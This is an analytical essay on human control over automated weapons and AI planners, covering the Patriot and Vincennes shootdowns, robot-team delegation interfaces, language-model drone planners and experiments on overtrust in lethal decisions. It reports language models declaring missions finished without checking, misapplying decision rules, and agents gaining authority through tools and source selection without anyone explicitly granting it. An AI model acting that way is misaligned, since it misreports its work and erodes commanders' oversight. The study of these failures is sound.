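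An isolated crew acting in haste can shoot down the wrong aircraft even when a computer plays little part in the decision. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing 176 people. The operator had about ten seconds to act, had no picture of the wider air traffic and could not reach superiors to ask for permission. Iran said that the crew had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts take this mistake as a sign that the weapon was in manual mode, because its software would not have misclassified an airliner as a cruise missile, which flies very differently.

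Ding looks for the cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. The contractor settled the requirements at the start, and soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changes had become too expensive. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot control panel could change the settings, and that the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and no one had found the resolve to fix it.

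Ding presents this as an alternative to theories that focus on how militaries run a system once they have it. It works better as an explanation for the crews' poor tools, and Hawley makes much the same complaint about procurement. It does not explain why commanders chose automatic mode, or why a part failed in a British aircraft.

### How the human part shrank

When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. The system included the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union. From 1988, upgrades gave the Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which required more automation. In 1991 crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Reports of near misses with friendly aircraft did not reduce that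 confidence. By 2003 automatic operation was normal and the crews were less experienced.

Bode and Watts argue that Patriot developers and users arrived at friendly fire "by degrees". Software updates, none of which alone took the decision away from people, accumulated until operators had a role that was minimal in normal operation and impossibly complex when something went wrong. Since 1987, US law had required an affirmative human decision before such a system fired, but nobody defined the phrase. Practice therefore changed while the law stayed the same, and each new arrangement helped set the standard for acceptable human control.

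Much of this supports the fourth claim. The Army said that Patriots had destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the share at less than 9%. Whichever figure is closer to the truth, the Army acted on its own figure, so a reputation for success can lead to delegation, just as actual success can.

The part of the claim about nobody deciding fits less well. Someone reversed the 1984 guidance, and in 1992 Hawley took his objections to the people developing the system and its training, without success. These were decisions, made by people who had heard the case against them. But nobody seems to have decided to combine an automatic weapon, crowded skies and inexperienced operators. The speed of ballistic missiles was also a reason to automate, unrelated to habit.

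The Army's experience also shows that delegation can be reversed. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. This counts against Simmons-Edler and colleagues' warning that returning to less autonomy is much harder once a system is in combat. But there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, so the order effectively took the Patriots out of the war. This did no harm only because Iraq had no more missiles for them to stop, and an army still under attack might have left automatic mode on.

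Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems but examined in detail only those that had shot down the wrong aircraft. That is a sensible way to find out how control fails, but it cannot show how often militaries automate a weapon step by step and keep their crews competent, because such cases would have drawn little attention.

### USS Vincennes: the right altitude on the wrong screen

The usual counterexample to over-trust is the American cruiser USS Vincennes' shootdown of Iran Air flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both airliners and military aircraft. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

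Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, published as the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Pentagon had first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at no more than 475 miles per hour, inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had supplied the correct altitude. Its tapes also showed the airliner sending the same transponder code continuously, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

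Later accounts overstate how well the computer performed. Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type and left that to human judgement, as Bode and Watts report from the Navy's inquiry, but *What is Human in Judgment?* states that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. Correct figures were available to the crew, who misread them or never found them. Bode and Watts describe the display accurately in their main account but later write that it showed the aircraft descending.

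Investigators first said that the crew made the mistake because they were expecting an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit one. Ding also points to the display, which showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. In the middle of a battle, operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed during development for the display to show changes in altitude. His managers resisted, partly for good reasons such as limited screen space and the risk of overloading the operators.

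Aegis may also have changed the label on the airliner's track without alerting anyone, and the old label may then have gone to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. A crew member who looked up the old label would have received accurate figures for the wrong aircraft, which really was descending. This reconstruction is uncertain, but if it is right, the people who reported a descent had believed the computer, so the case is a bad example of people trusting a machine too little.

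The air-warfare officer could have seen the climb on the display but did not check what others had told him. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the inquiry faulted an officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. At least some of the crew's unearned trust was in colleagues. The nearby frigate USS Sides had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held his fire because the aircraft did not behave like a warplane. His better judgement cannot be credited to simpler equipment, because the captain and crew were different too.

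A commander who blamed only over-trust would tell crews to be more sceptical. More scepticism might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have made the airliner's climb easier to see. It would also lead crews to reject real warnings. Given nine real warnings and two false ones, a crew that rejected half of them at random would on average spare one friendly aircraft and let four or five missiles through. To do better, the crew needs a way to tell false warnings from real ones in the time it has.

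The Navy partly recognised this in its response. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to modify the displays that showed approaching targets and to test operators psychologically for combat. An indicator that an aircraft is climbing helps a crew whether or not they trust the computer. In the invented strike, the nearest equivalent would be to show the operator when someone last looked inside the warehouse, beside the planner's estimate of how many people are in it.

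## Giving robot teams a goal: from RoboFlag to language-model planners

Over about 20 years, upgrades and habit, rather than the crews' own choices, determined how much of the Patriot crews' work the computer took over. Some researchers wanted operators to delegate but to decide for themselves how much and when, and they built interfaces to test the idea. Their experiments are the best evidence that goal-level tasking can work.

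### Calling a play

In the early 2000s Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed an interface named Playbook after the book of moves that a sports team practises. Every player knows the moves, so a coach can direct the whole team with a word or two. Similarly, an operator can tell a group of robots to patrol a border, and the software works out where each one goes. When necessary, the operator can also choose which robots take part or send one to a particular spot.

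The four versions of the invented strike would then no longer be separate kinds of order. For example, an operator could call a play for cutting off a supply route and let the planner pick the drones and the weapon, but still take over choosing the target if they noticed something odd about the southern warehouse.

Researchers call this adaptable automation. In *adaptive* automation, the system instead decides when to take over a task or hand it back. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* explains that adaptive automation may surprise users, while adaptable automation gives them the extra job of deciding what to automate.

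Adaptive automation has had some good results. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had people supervise a drone and a ground robot, answer radio messages, and watch a map for icons that moved. In some conditions, software identified the drone's targets for them. With this help, people noticed more of the changes on the map, which they still had to watch themselves. They also understood the situation better and reported less workload. They noticed the most changes when the software stepped in only if they were missing too many.

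### Eight ways to capture a flag

The main test of Playbook was a computer game called RoboFlag, in which each side has the same number of robots and tries to capture the other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with it. In the first, people could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend, and the delegation interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. In the second, people performed better when they could use both automated plays and manual control than when they had only one, though their workload rose slightly.

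In RoboFlag, players who could both delegate and take back control did better than players who could only delegate. This result supports flexible delegation, but gives no particular support to orders that state only an objective.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa describes in detail in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (2005). They differed in the kind of command a player could give and in how many robots received it. A waypoint sends a robot to a spot on the map. A play is a ready-made behaviour, such as circling in defence or patrolling the border. A super-play sets several robots to attack, defend or do a mix of both.

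| Commands available | One robot at a time | All robots together | Any number the player chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
| Plays | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Super-plays | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| All three | Not tested | Not tested | Fully flexible |

Players did better with the flexible interfaces when there were four robots, but this advantage disappeared with eight. They reported more workload with eight robots than with four, and more when they had only waypoints than when they had plays.

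Furukawa, who had taken part in the study, suspected that managing so many options added enough mental work to cancel out the benefit of flexibility. He built a computer model of a player and ran it 1,000 times for each combination of interface and number of robots. The model's workload was high with the fully flexible interface, particularly with eight robots, much as real players had reported. But Furukawa had built in the assumption that people take longer to decide when they have more options, so the agreement is weak support for his explanation. He also changed another assumption after the first results for two of the interfaces came out too low.

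The option to add detail helped players with four robots but had no net benefit with eight. Whatever the cause, that is a problem for anyone who relies on the operator to add detail when it matters. Winning more often also does not show that players understood what their robots were doing. Two years later, *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* called this evidence preliminary and said that much more work was needed to learn whether the benefits of delegation would hold under high workload and stress.

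### One commander and a hundred robots

Some of that work came later from OFFSET, a field programme to develop tactics for swarms of drones and ground robots in cities. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), by Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker, reports the results for the people in charge of one team's swarm. The team included SIFT, the company that had published Miller and Parasuraman's early report on playbooks.

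The trials took place in mock towns at military training sites, and the number of vehicles grew with each exercise until it passed 100. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, a commander chose a play and adjusted it slightly, like a quarterback in American football. Every ten minutes, the commanders reported their workload and how stressed or tired they felt.

Adams told Mobility Engineering in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the supervisors' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions. This shows that a trained person can direct a very large group through plays, outdoors and in bad weather. It is consistent with RoboFlag, where people could also manage eight robots but gained nothing from the extra flexibility.

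The timing of the overload is more worrying. ZME Science reports that it often came when commanders had to devise new tactics or reconsider who was doing what, and depended less on the number of robots. A playbook lets the operator add detail at these moments, but a commander whose play has just failed may not have time to do so.

The phrase "one person" also needs some qualification. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided the human work among five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and turned them into a plan. An operator commanded the robots directly, watched events and recommended tactics. An engineer looked after the swarm's health, and an operations officer and support staff worked in the field. If an army kept only the commander because software could do the other jobs, it would also lose the person whose job included telling the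 commander that the plan was going wrong.

### From a playbook to a plain sentence

Engineers write plays in advance and operators learn what each one does, but a language model can make a plan for an order that no existing play covers. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a user types what a group of drones should achieve, and the software carries out the mission from take-off to landing with no person involved during the flight. The missions were civilian and the drones were simulated.

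Suppose the user orders the drones to cover a field of 400 by 300 metres, within certain altitude limits. The language model already has standing instructions to coordinate drones, keep them a safe distance apart and verify their condition. It infers what the user wants and what limits apply from the order and these instructions. It then searches a directory of the available drones, sensors and software services, and reads each drone's position and battery level.

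The model can divide the work by calling a planning tool, which splits the field into a grid and assigns a drone to the centre of each cell. Each drone must fly high enough for its camera to see the corners of its cell. If *r* is the distance from the centre of the cell to a corner, the required height is *r* / tan(*v*/2), where *v* is the camera's angle of view. If 12 drones each covered a square with sides of 100 metres, *r* would be about 71 metres. A drone whose camera has a 90-degree view would then have to fly at about 71 metres, since the tangent of 45 degrees is 1.

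The model then calls other tools to make each drone take off and go to its place. The drones' software rejects some impossible commands, such as a take-off to a height of zero. Reports on position and progress go back to the model, which uses them to choose the next step until the drones have landed. If the model reports the job finished without checking, repeats itself without making progress or tries to stop while drones are still in the air, the system inserts a message with an instruction to check again. Iannoli and colleagues wrote these messages after the same failures recurred in early tests.

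The user has chosen the area and the range of altitudes, while the software has chosen each drone's position, height and route, and the order of events. This is close to the column in the table for the invented strike where the operator leaves the means to the planner.

Iannoli and colleagues ran four missions ten times each with several language models and ten drones. The drones had to cover the field with the planning tool, cover it without the tool, form a star without colliding, and collect readings from sensors, then decide whether to water a field.

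| Successful runs | Field, with planning tool | Field, without it (easier test) | Star | Watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A sixth, much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, completed two of its star runs and none of the watering runs. All six models date from 2025, and later ones are much more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to what a planner could do now. How the models failed is more informative.

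GPT-5.2 faced an easier test without the planning tool than with it, though Iannoli and colleagues interpret the results as showing that it did far better without the tool. With the tool, every drone had to reach its place, land and switch off its motors. Without it, a run succeeded if at least one drone took off and landed inside the field and none collided. GPT-5.2 often got the drones to their places but then failed to end the mission properly. An army that used only the easier test would have ranked GPT-5.2 first.

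In the watering mission, the rule was to water the field if average humidity was 57% or less, or if the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs, but made the right decision in only 40%. The field needed water about half the time, so they could have done as well by guessing at random. GPT-5.2 tended to water unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended to skip watering that was needed. GLM 4.7 applied the rule correctly every time.

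The operator in the invented strike sets a similar rule, to turn back if anyone is within 200 metres. A planner could gather the right pictures and still misapply the rule. The two models also erred in opposite directions, so an operator who had learned that one planner was too cautious would be badly prepared for an update that made it too bold.

### What a playbook gave the operator

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, conceded that people usually can't be aware of everything automation is doing and why if it is to save them any mental work. He proposed that what the system reports to them should depend on how they delegated the task. A person who has called a familiar play knows roughly what should happen, so the system can mostly report departures from the play.

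A sentence typed to a language model provides much less of this shared expectation. The same order can produce different plans, and in the drone experiments, runs differed only because the models' output varied. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) describes two headquarters that give the same problem to the same planning system and receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake. An operator can learn what "patrol the border" means by watching it fifty times, but one who watches fifty different plans for cutting off a supply route may learn that the planner is usually right and still be unable to predict what it will do next.

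Changes during the flight are also easy to miss. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser cite an experiment by Paula Durlach in which people watched for changes on a military map. They noticed 79% of the icons that moved, but only 37% when something else happened on the screen at the same time, such as a window closing. An operator who is answering a message while a planner revises ten drones' routes is in the same situation.

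### Approving the plan in stages

Other designers have required a person to approve the plan before any robot moves. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, tested such a planner with three simulated drones looking for survivors. The operator sees a short summary of the plan and can open the model's reasoning and the computer code. If the operator rejects the plan, the objection becomes a constraint on the next version.

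Ten drone operators each tried this system and three alternatives in ten disaster scenes. Compared with a traditional interface, it reduced completion time by 64%, raised the success rate by 7% and lowered workload ratings by 43%. Confirmation removes only the errors that the operator catches, and in the flight-planning experiments experienced people readily accepted a finished plan. Ji and colleagues' claim that confirmation removes the risk of language-model errors during execution is therefore far too strong.

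The system in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) involves the operator earlier and more often. Its robots respond to an accident at a chemical plant. The software works out which sequences of tasks obey rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and time. For example, a rule can require robots to rescue the injured before they repair a tank. A language model then breaks each task into steps, and a separate program assigns the steps to robots. The operator can confirm or correct the list of tasks, choose among the proposed steps, mark areas to explore, and steer a robot directly.

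In simulations, the system completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 76% for the best alternative. Few automation studies show the benefit of human checking so clearly. Without it, planning took about 3 seconds instead of 15, but the plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 98 to 57.

However, the operators had many errors to correct. A better language model would make fewer, and the cockpit experiments suggest that operators might then stop checking for them. The comparison also doesn't show how many errors a person would catch in a system that was nearly always right.

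The checking was also demanding. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one operator performed 140 actions on the interface, or about one every five seconds, mostly to identify and verify what the robots had seen. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the operator's involvement as sparse. In a separate study with 18 volunteers, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79 with the system. Workload ratings fell by 49% and measured physiological stress by about 11%, but the abstract wrongly presents the 49% as the reduction in stress.

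Staged approval has some support among practitioners. *Designing by Degree* asked experts to assess three ways of dividing the work on an uncrewed naval vessel: delegating tasks throughout, delegating goals throughout, or delegating different amounts at different stages of a decision. The experts thought the mixed arrangement best reflected operational, legal and technical realities. The study collected opinions about a design and did not measure how crews would perform, but those opinions fit Rovira's finding that people's performance suffers little when software organises the facts and much more when it wrongly recommends an action.

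### Choosing where to look

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues begin with its announcement and ask whether the testing that militaries promise for such systems can support the militaries' claims about them. Their wider argument is directly relevant to the fourth claim, that organisations hand over more and more to AI without anyone deciding to.

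They describe any system of command by who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. Introducing AI agents changes all three, they write, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so". Their main example is an agent that chooses which sources to query. In one scenario, software maintains a shared map of ships and aircraft for a naval task group, judges where the map has gaps, and decides which radars, aircraft or allied networks to query. Nobody has authorised it to make a command decision, but its choices about what to look for determine what information the commander has to work with.

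In the invented strike, a planner might request radar images of the roads but not the recent photographs of the southern warehouse. The operator could carefully read every document the planner supplied and find no sign of the families. Most experiments on complacency gave people a reliable gauge or hidden reading that would have revealed the error, but here the operator would first have to suspect that evidence was missing.

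Human staff also choose which sources to consult, so a commander has never seen everything. But the commander can ask an intelligence officer why nobody photographed the estate, and officers talking to one another may notice the omission first. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance, and a coordinating agent combines their work. Each plan may be sound on its own but assume a different timetable from the others, and the staff conversations that would have revealed the mismatch no longer take place.

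A similar shift can happen when somebody adds a tool. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent can exercise whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander has explicitly granted it. In the drone system that Iannoli and colleagues built, the model searches the directory during the mission to find what is available. If an army used such a system, a technician who registered a new type of drone would be making a routine database entry, but it would widen the range of weapons open to the planner. The planner might then start to use the new drone without any change to the operator's order.

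This supports only part of the fourth claim. The human role in operating the Patriot shrank over two decades as confidence in the system grew, whereas an agent that chooses its own sources has that power from the day it is installed, before it has succeeded at anything. Someone does decide to buy the system and connect it to the data, but that person may not understand that authority is changing hands. Richard and colleagues reached their conclusions by comparing 240 published testing practices with the properties of AI agents. They did not observe a headquarters before and after it adopted an agent, and they acknowledge that no empirical testing has been done.

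### Do operators keep adding detail?

A playbook that lets operators specify the target, the hour and the acceptable harm gives them more control only if they sometimes do so. If they all soon learn to call the play and leave the rest to the planner, the playbook works in practice like an interface that accepts only an objective.

None of these studies measured whether that happens. The RoboFlag games and the swarm simulations lasted minutes, and the OFFSET exercises lasted days. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and record how much detail they added to each order.

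The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' volunteers. The three with relevant professional experience intervened an average of 1.1 times, compared with 0.3 for the other 15, and their plans scored slightly higher, at 9.8 against 9.0. People who knew the work apparently saw more to change. That is encouraging for an army with experienced officers, but less so once they are replaced by officers who never did the job by hand, as Bainbridge feared. With only three experts, though, the difference could easily be due to those particular people rather than their experience.

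If operators add less detail to their orders over time, that would not prove they had lost control. Suppose an operator specifies the hour of attack in 60 of the first 100 orders and in 5 of 100 orders six months later. The planner may have improved and may now choose the hour the operator would have chosen, or the operator may have stopped thinking about who is in the building at that hour. Richard and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in approvals, which become more common both when a system gets better and when approval becomes routine. They advise counting the recommendations that operators reject and recording why.

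Planting errors in training could also help distinguish operators who agree with the planner from those who aren't paying attention. If the planner's usual choice of hour were wrong, operators who had left the hour to the planner only because they agreed with it should still specify a different one.

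## Experiments on lethal decisions: who trusts the AI too much, and who too little

The fifth claim is that the weaknesses revealed by experiments like RoboFlag and Skitka's carry over to lethal decisions in combat. Those experiments used a game and a simulated flight, so mistakes harmed no one. Nobody can ethically test the claim with real weapons, so researchers ask people to make simulated decisions to kill and give them advice from a machine. The results conflict. Some participants deferred to a robot whose advice was random, while others ignored an AI system or trusted it less than a human officer.

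### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants decided whether to fire missiles from a drone at 12 places. For each decision, they saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They answered again and then chose whether to fire.

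To make participants take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing. The robot described itself as fallible and told participants that the decision was theirs. It did not actually process the images, and it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

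| | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The decisions to fire followed the same pattern. After the robot disagreed, participants went against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

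A robot that disagrees at random does harm because people are usually right. If they are right 70% of the time, about 70% of its objections are wrong. The robot objected in half the trials and people almost never changed their answers in the other half, so the loss over the whole task was about half the loss shown in the table.

Participants would have had difficulty working out that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues thought they might have done so. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about four trials out of 12, and this one disagreed in six. Participants had little else to judge it by, because nobody told them whether their answers were correct. They were also unsure of themselves, with an average confidence of about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers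 had been less confident than those who did not. Part of what the researchers call overtrust was therefore a sensible response by people who could not tell how good the robot was.

But participants also had no good reason to think the robot was better than they were, and in the second experiment they rated it much better at the task than themselves. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68% of cases when a humanlike robot disagreed with them and in 65% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box.

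When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points, even though its agreement was as worthless as its disagreement. This effect would be hard to find in military records, because the person's decision doesn't change. In the invented strike, an operator might feel uneasy about the southern warehouse, see that the planner rates it clear, and stop worrying. A log would record only that the two agreed.

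Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians. They also resisted the robot more when their first answer had been right, so they were still using their own judgement.

The researchers acknowledge that the task looks nothing like real targeting, and they did not recruit people with military expertise. Unlike Skitka's students in the cockpit experiments, who could have glanced at a reliable gauge, these participants had nothing to look at except a photograph with the symbol removed. The experiment shows how far people defer when they are unsure and cannot check, but it provides little evidence about whether they would check if they could.

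### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) taught participants to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by visible features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters described it as either extensively trained and tested or still in training.

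The 9,000 participants came in equal numbers from nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

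These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, whether the AI's advice led them to correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. A fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they resisted all advice. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

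The high-score end of the curve is also based on few people. The highest score was 0.86, but about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions correctly. Because nobody assigned participants to learn about AI, those who had learned about it may also differ from the rest in other ways. Even so, an army should be wary of assuming that a short introductory course will make its operators more careful. If the curve is right and also describes how one person changes while learning, such a course could make people who had known nothing about AI rely on it more.

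How the adviser was described also affected how often participants changed their answers. They did so most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in training, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human.

### West Point cadets and the public

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Horowitz and Kahn worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to give the same task to 236 of the academy's cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

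| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Failed to take correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all rounds analysed, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

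The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored about twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI, and were both more enthusiastic about its benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets rejected than accepted the statement that AI is more accurate than people, while far more of the public accepted it than rejected it.

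The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the cadets kept their own answers more often because they were better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52%, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers accounted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. If skill does explain part of the result, the result is less reassuring for goal-level tasking, because the cadets would have resisted bad advice by being able to do the job themselves. Operators may lose that ability when a planner does the job for them.

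The public also took part earlier, in 2022, while the cadets took part in May 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The researchers argue, correctly, that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but trust in the adviser might depend on it. The public came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

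The figures for correct advice need even more care. The researchers call failure to take correct advice algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But the AI was right in only about half the rounds, or roughly 258 of the cadets' 516. If 229 of those rounds showed aversion, cadets ignored correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe.

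The count most likely includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. The number of rounds supports this, because 236 cadets would have had about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total, whether or not they agreed with it. If cadets were right as often as they were during practice, the cadet and the AI simply agreed in about 200 of the 229 cases. That would leave about 30 cases in which a cadet was wrong and rejected a correction, out of about 60 chances to accept one. Cadets may therefore have rejected around half of the corrections they needed, but this is a rough estimate based on few cases.

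Even a genuine refusal to switch may reflect confidence in one's first answer, as the researchers note, rather than distrust of AI. Someone who is sure that the aircraft has a tapered wing will ignore a colleague as readily as a computer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that cadets resist wrong advice than that they are averse to algorithms.

### Israeli soldiers who preferred a human officer

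Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky imitated military work more closely in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human officers. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective, or might prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable for its errors.

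*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from an intelligence officer than when it came from the AI system, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and adds that explanations led participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully.

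This is the best counter-evidence to the critics' argument. The sample is large, the participants belong to an armed force, and the replica resembles a real system more closely than a talking robot does. Shereshevsky rightly complains that legal and ethical scholars often repeat, without evidence, the assumption that people will approve whatever an AI recommends. These soldiers did not treat the AI's recommendations as orders, and anyone who claims that soldiers always will has to explain that result.

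However, the experiment compared AI advice only with advice from a person, and soldiers can trust a machine less than a person and still show automation bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers approve 90% of strikes recommended by officers and 80% of those recommended by software, but only half of the strikes in each group are justified. The soldiers trust the software less, but they still approve far too many of its strikes. The experiment found no extra deference to AI, but participants may still have deferred too much to both.

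A lower approval rate alone doesn't establish algorithm aversion, because the machine's advice may not have deserved more trust. If the machine supplied intelligence exactly as good as the officers', the soldiers were inconsistent, but they may have trusted the officers too much rather than the machine too little. In a real headquarters, they could also have good reasons to trust officers more, since an officer can answer questions about a source and can face a court martial for inventing one.

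For the same reason, it is too early to call the effect of explanations an improvement. They removed the difference between the two kinds of adviser, which is desirable if the intelligence was equally good. But more detail might also lead people to approve a bad recommendation because it looks well supported. *What is Human in Judgment?* warns that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. To find out whether an explanation helps, an army would have to plant some bad recommendations and count how many of them people reject with and without the explanation.

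A soldier who rejects a machine's recommendation out of aversion is plainly exercising control, so aversion is evidence against the idea that operators only press a button. But it can still lead to deadly errors. In the invented strike, the planner might correctly warn that families have moved into the southern warehouse, and an operator who distrusts it might dismiss the warning as another false alarm.

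### Labels on a video and advice on a moral dilemma

The Australian Army's research centre published an experiment in which AI seemed to make no difference. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers act as gunners with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached friendly soldiers, and either clicked the mouse to shoot the person or let the clip run to the end. The rules allowed them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

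Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the experimenters made some of the labels wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels detectably affected the decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they could see for themselves not to rely on the labels. They point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume people will pay attention to it, and sometimes people may not.

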